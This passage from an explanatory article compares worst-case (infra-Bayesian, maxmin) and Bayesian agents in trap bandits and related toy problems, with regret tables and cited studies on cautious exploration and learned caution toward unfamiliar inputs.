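The same study tested caution in a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, or arms, with unknown rewards. One of the two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which arm is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000.

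All the agents had an ordinary prior over which arm gave more reward. The Bayesian agents also assigned a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no weights to the safe and risky worlds and judged each arm by the worse of the two. The table shows results for agents that always took the arm with the highest value. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

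| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior was right. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. That agent still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

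The regret figures show how wrong a prior had to be to cause this. If each pull of the trapped arm has a chance *c* of catastrophe, it loses 1,000*c* − 0.4 on average compared with the other arm. The regrets in risky worlds are multiples of 9.6, which implies that *c* is 1%. The maximum of 960 then corresponds to 100 pulls, as does the maximum of 40 in safe worlds, where each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4. An agent that pulled the trapped arm every time would have a catastrophe in 63% of such runs, close to the 65% in the table.

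Suppose a Bayesian agent knows which arm pays more and gives probability *w* to the world being risky. It values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 10*w* and the other arm at 0.3, so it avoids the trap whenever *w* is above 4%. A developer who set *w* at 5% when the true probability was 99% would still have built an agent that avoided the trap. The experiment shows that a worst-case rule protects against an extreme error in the prior, but a moderately cautious prior would have given the same protection.

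The infra-Bayesian agent also needed a developer to anticipate the trap. Its hypothesis set included a risky world with the right catastrophe. Without that hypothesis, it would have pulled the arm with the higher reward, like any other agent.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 out of a possible 40, meaning it pulled the worse arm 99% of the time. Learning which arm gave more reward made its results worse, because that arm is the trap in the risky world. Medians leave out the rare risky worlds, where a Bayesian agent with a 1% prior loses about 600. Including them raises the Bayesian agent's average regret to about 7, still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's average of about 39. Caution therefore increased average regret here, even after accounting for the catastrophes it prevented.

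### Why worst-case agents can stop learning

The trap bandit shows one way a cautious agent can stop learning. Safe and risky worlds differ only in what happens when the agent pulls the higher-reward arm. An agent that avoids this arm gets no evidence about the danger, so it has no reason to become less cautious.

An agent can also treat its evidence as irrelevant. In another of the study's experiments, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities anew in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4, and would continue even if the first arm had yielded more a thousand times. The study's justification is that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its probability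 of reward once the agent switched. If the probabilities are instead fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per round for as long as it plays.

Some ways of updating a set of distributions prevent learning altogether. In Heyen's second urn, for example, a prior that was certain of a white ball never changed. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves more generally that, under two well-known updating rules, an agent that starts with no prior information can't learn from data, however strong the data are. One of these rules updates every distribution by Bayes' rule.

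In other problems, a maxmin agent can learn, but learning doesn't improve its worst-case guarantee. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, after which the agent returns to the start and chooses again. Suppose *p* is fixed but could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that picks its action by a fair coin toss every time reaches the good state half the time on average, whatever *p* is. No policy can guarantee more, because *p* might be one half.

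But consider an agent that tosses a coin only the first time, then repeats any action that succeeded and switches after a failure. From the second choice on, it reaches the good state with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which is never below one half and is 82% when *p* is 0.9. This policy is at least as good as tossing a coin for every *p*, and better for every *p* except one half. Yet maxmin gives the two policies the same value, so a maxmin agent could toss coins forever.

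### Exploring with partial hypotheses

Judging a cautious agent by its regret can give it a reason to learn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies agents whose hypotheses each assign every arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. In each round, an adversary may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The agent's regret is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis. To keep regret low, the agent must therefore find out which hypothesis is true, or at least which one's guarantees hold.

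Suppose there are two hypotheses about two arms:

| Hypothesis | Average reward guaranteed by arm A | Average reward guaranteed by arm B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An agent that applies maxmin across both hypotheses always picks arm B. If the first hypothesis is true, the agent's regret can grow by 0.1 every round. A better learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic within each one. It tries arm A because that arm guarantees 0.6 under the first hypothesis. If arm A's average is clearly lower, the learner rejects that hypothesis and moves to arm B. If the average stays at 0.6 or above, the learner does not need to know which hypothesis is true.

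*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) turns this idea into an efficient algorithm for hypotheses that impose linear constraints on the average outcome. A simple version plays one arm for a block of *n* rounds, averages the outcomes and checks whether the average fits its current estimate of what the constraints allow. If not, it widens the estimate. Longer blocks give more accurate averages but waste more rounds on bad arms. Over *T* rounds, the best block length gives a regret of roughly *T*^(2/3), and a more refined algorithm reduces it to roughly √*T*. For a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

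The refined algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But Kosoy and Pathak prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to problems with states. Some of its hypotheses include a recommended action for each state but no predictions about the other actions, so an agent can learn something useful without a complete model of its environment.

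This kind of exploration suits problems where mistakes are tolerable. In the trap bandit, an optimistic learner would start by assuming the world is safe and pull the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe. The regret guarantee allows this because it weakens as the range of possible rewards grows. A developer therefore has to choose between an agent that may never discover that the world is safe and one that may discover the danger by causing the catastrophe. More cautious exploration would need another source of evidence, such as a simulator or a person who knows about the trap.

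Another option is to reward exploration directly. In *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, Li, Fei and Fei (2025) analyse an ambiguity-averse agent that receives a bonus for randomising its actions. They prove that, in a standard class of control problems, the best amount of randomisation depends on how uncertain the agent is about the noise in its environment.

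### Learning how to treat the unfamiliar

In all these designs, a developer decides in advance how cautious the agent will be. In 2022, Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to have agents learn from experience how cautious to be. They first trained 20 networks separately to choose between urns of ten marbles, in which green marbles were worth 1, red marbles −1 and white marbles 0. When an urn contained a colour that none of the networks had seen, their estimates of the urn's value differed, and the differences grew with the number of unfamiliar marbles.

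A second network then learned to use the average and spread of the 20 estimates to choose an urn. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the first 20 networks. Its inputs did not include the marbles themselves. Otherwise, it might have learned to recognize blue ones and ignore the spread, leaving it with no useful response to other new colours.

The test used yellow marbles, which were new to all the networks. If blue marbles had given a reward of −1 in training, the agent increasingly preferred an urn of white marbles as the number of yellow marbles in the other urn rose. If blue marbles had given a reward of 1 or more, it increasingly preferred the urn with the yellow marbles.

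Grau-Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world, where each agent had 80 steps to collect marbles scattered around a room. Some were grey, a colour the agents had not seen before. The agent that had lost reward from blue marbles collected fewer grey marbles than the agent that had gained reward from blue ones. It also collected slightly fewer green marbles because it had more obstacles to avoid.

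Training still rewarded the average payoff, so this caution is an ambiguity-neutral response to a history in which unfamiliar things were usually bad. The caution helps if the new things the agent meets in use are bad about as often as those in training. If they are mostly harmless, the agent will be too cautious, and an agent trained mostly on harmless new things will seek out danger when used in a more hazardous setting.

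The method also needs the 20 networks to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The ensembles trained on blood cells didn't disagree about ultrasound images, so a second network that relied on their disagreement would have treated those images as familiar.

### What has been tried beyond simple problems

The grid world, with 64 accessible tiles, is the largest environment in these experiments. The infra-Bayesian agent handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes, no changing states and a small set of hypotheses. It stores only the extreme points of its set of distributions, because the others never determine the worst case. This works when there are few such points, but nobody has shown that it works with the large neural networks that current AI agents use. Its developers list planning over several steps, continuous states and large hypothesis classes as future work.

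Robust Markov decision processes have a more complete theory. For a finite problem with rectangular ambiguity sets, a planner can compute the best worst-case policy using much the same methods as for an ordinary Markov decision process. But the planner needs a list of states and an ambiguity set for each action in each state. For a warehouse robot, engineers might build these from a map and maintenance records. For a software agent working across the open internet, no such list exists, and a developer would first have to decide what counts as a state.
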